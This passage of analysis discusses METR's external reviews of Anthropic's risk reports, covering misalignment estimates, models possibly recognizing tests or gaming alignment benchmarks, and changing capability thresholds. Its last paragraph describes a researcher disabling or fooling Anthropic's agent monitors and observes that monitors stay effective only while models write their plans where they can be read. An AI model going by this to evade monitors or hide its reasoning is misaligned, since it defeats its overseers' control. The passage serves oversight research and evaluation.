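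Anthropic could fairly reply that it never claimed to have ruled out misalignment. It had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", and its report lists reasons the estimate might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR described its review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, so Anthropic may have had better evidence that it didn't include. On the other hand, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker to METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

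It is also unclear whether any company could have met METR's standard. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two organizations with much of the same evidence could therefore still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since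 its previous report. Thresholds need version numbers as much as tasks do, so that readers can tell whether the model or the threshold has changed.

METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, the model's limited capabilities, is also likely to weaken with time. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier risk report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning that the evaluations didn't make obvious, but considered this unlikely and the risk low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. A year later it relied on limited capabilities again, although Anthropic's models had improved greatly and METR's hardest tasks could no longer measure their limits. A company that releases a model on these grounds should state in advance which capability would make the argument fail, and have a test ready that is hard enough to detect it.

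One way to estimate q is to have a person play the dangerous model. METR did this in 2026, when one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, a conclusion that holds only while models have to write down their plans where a monitor can read them.
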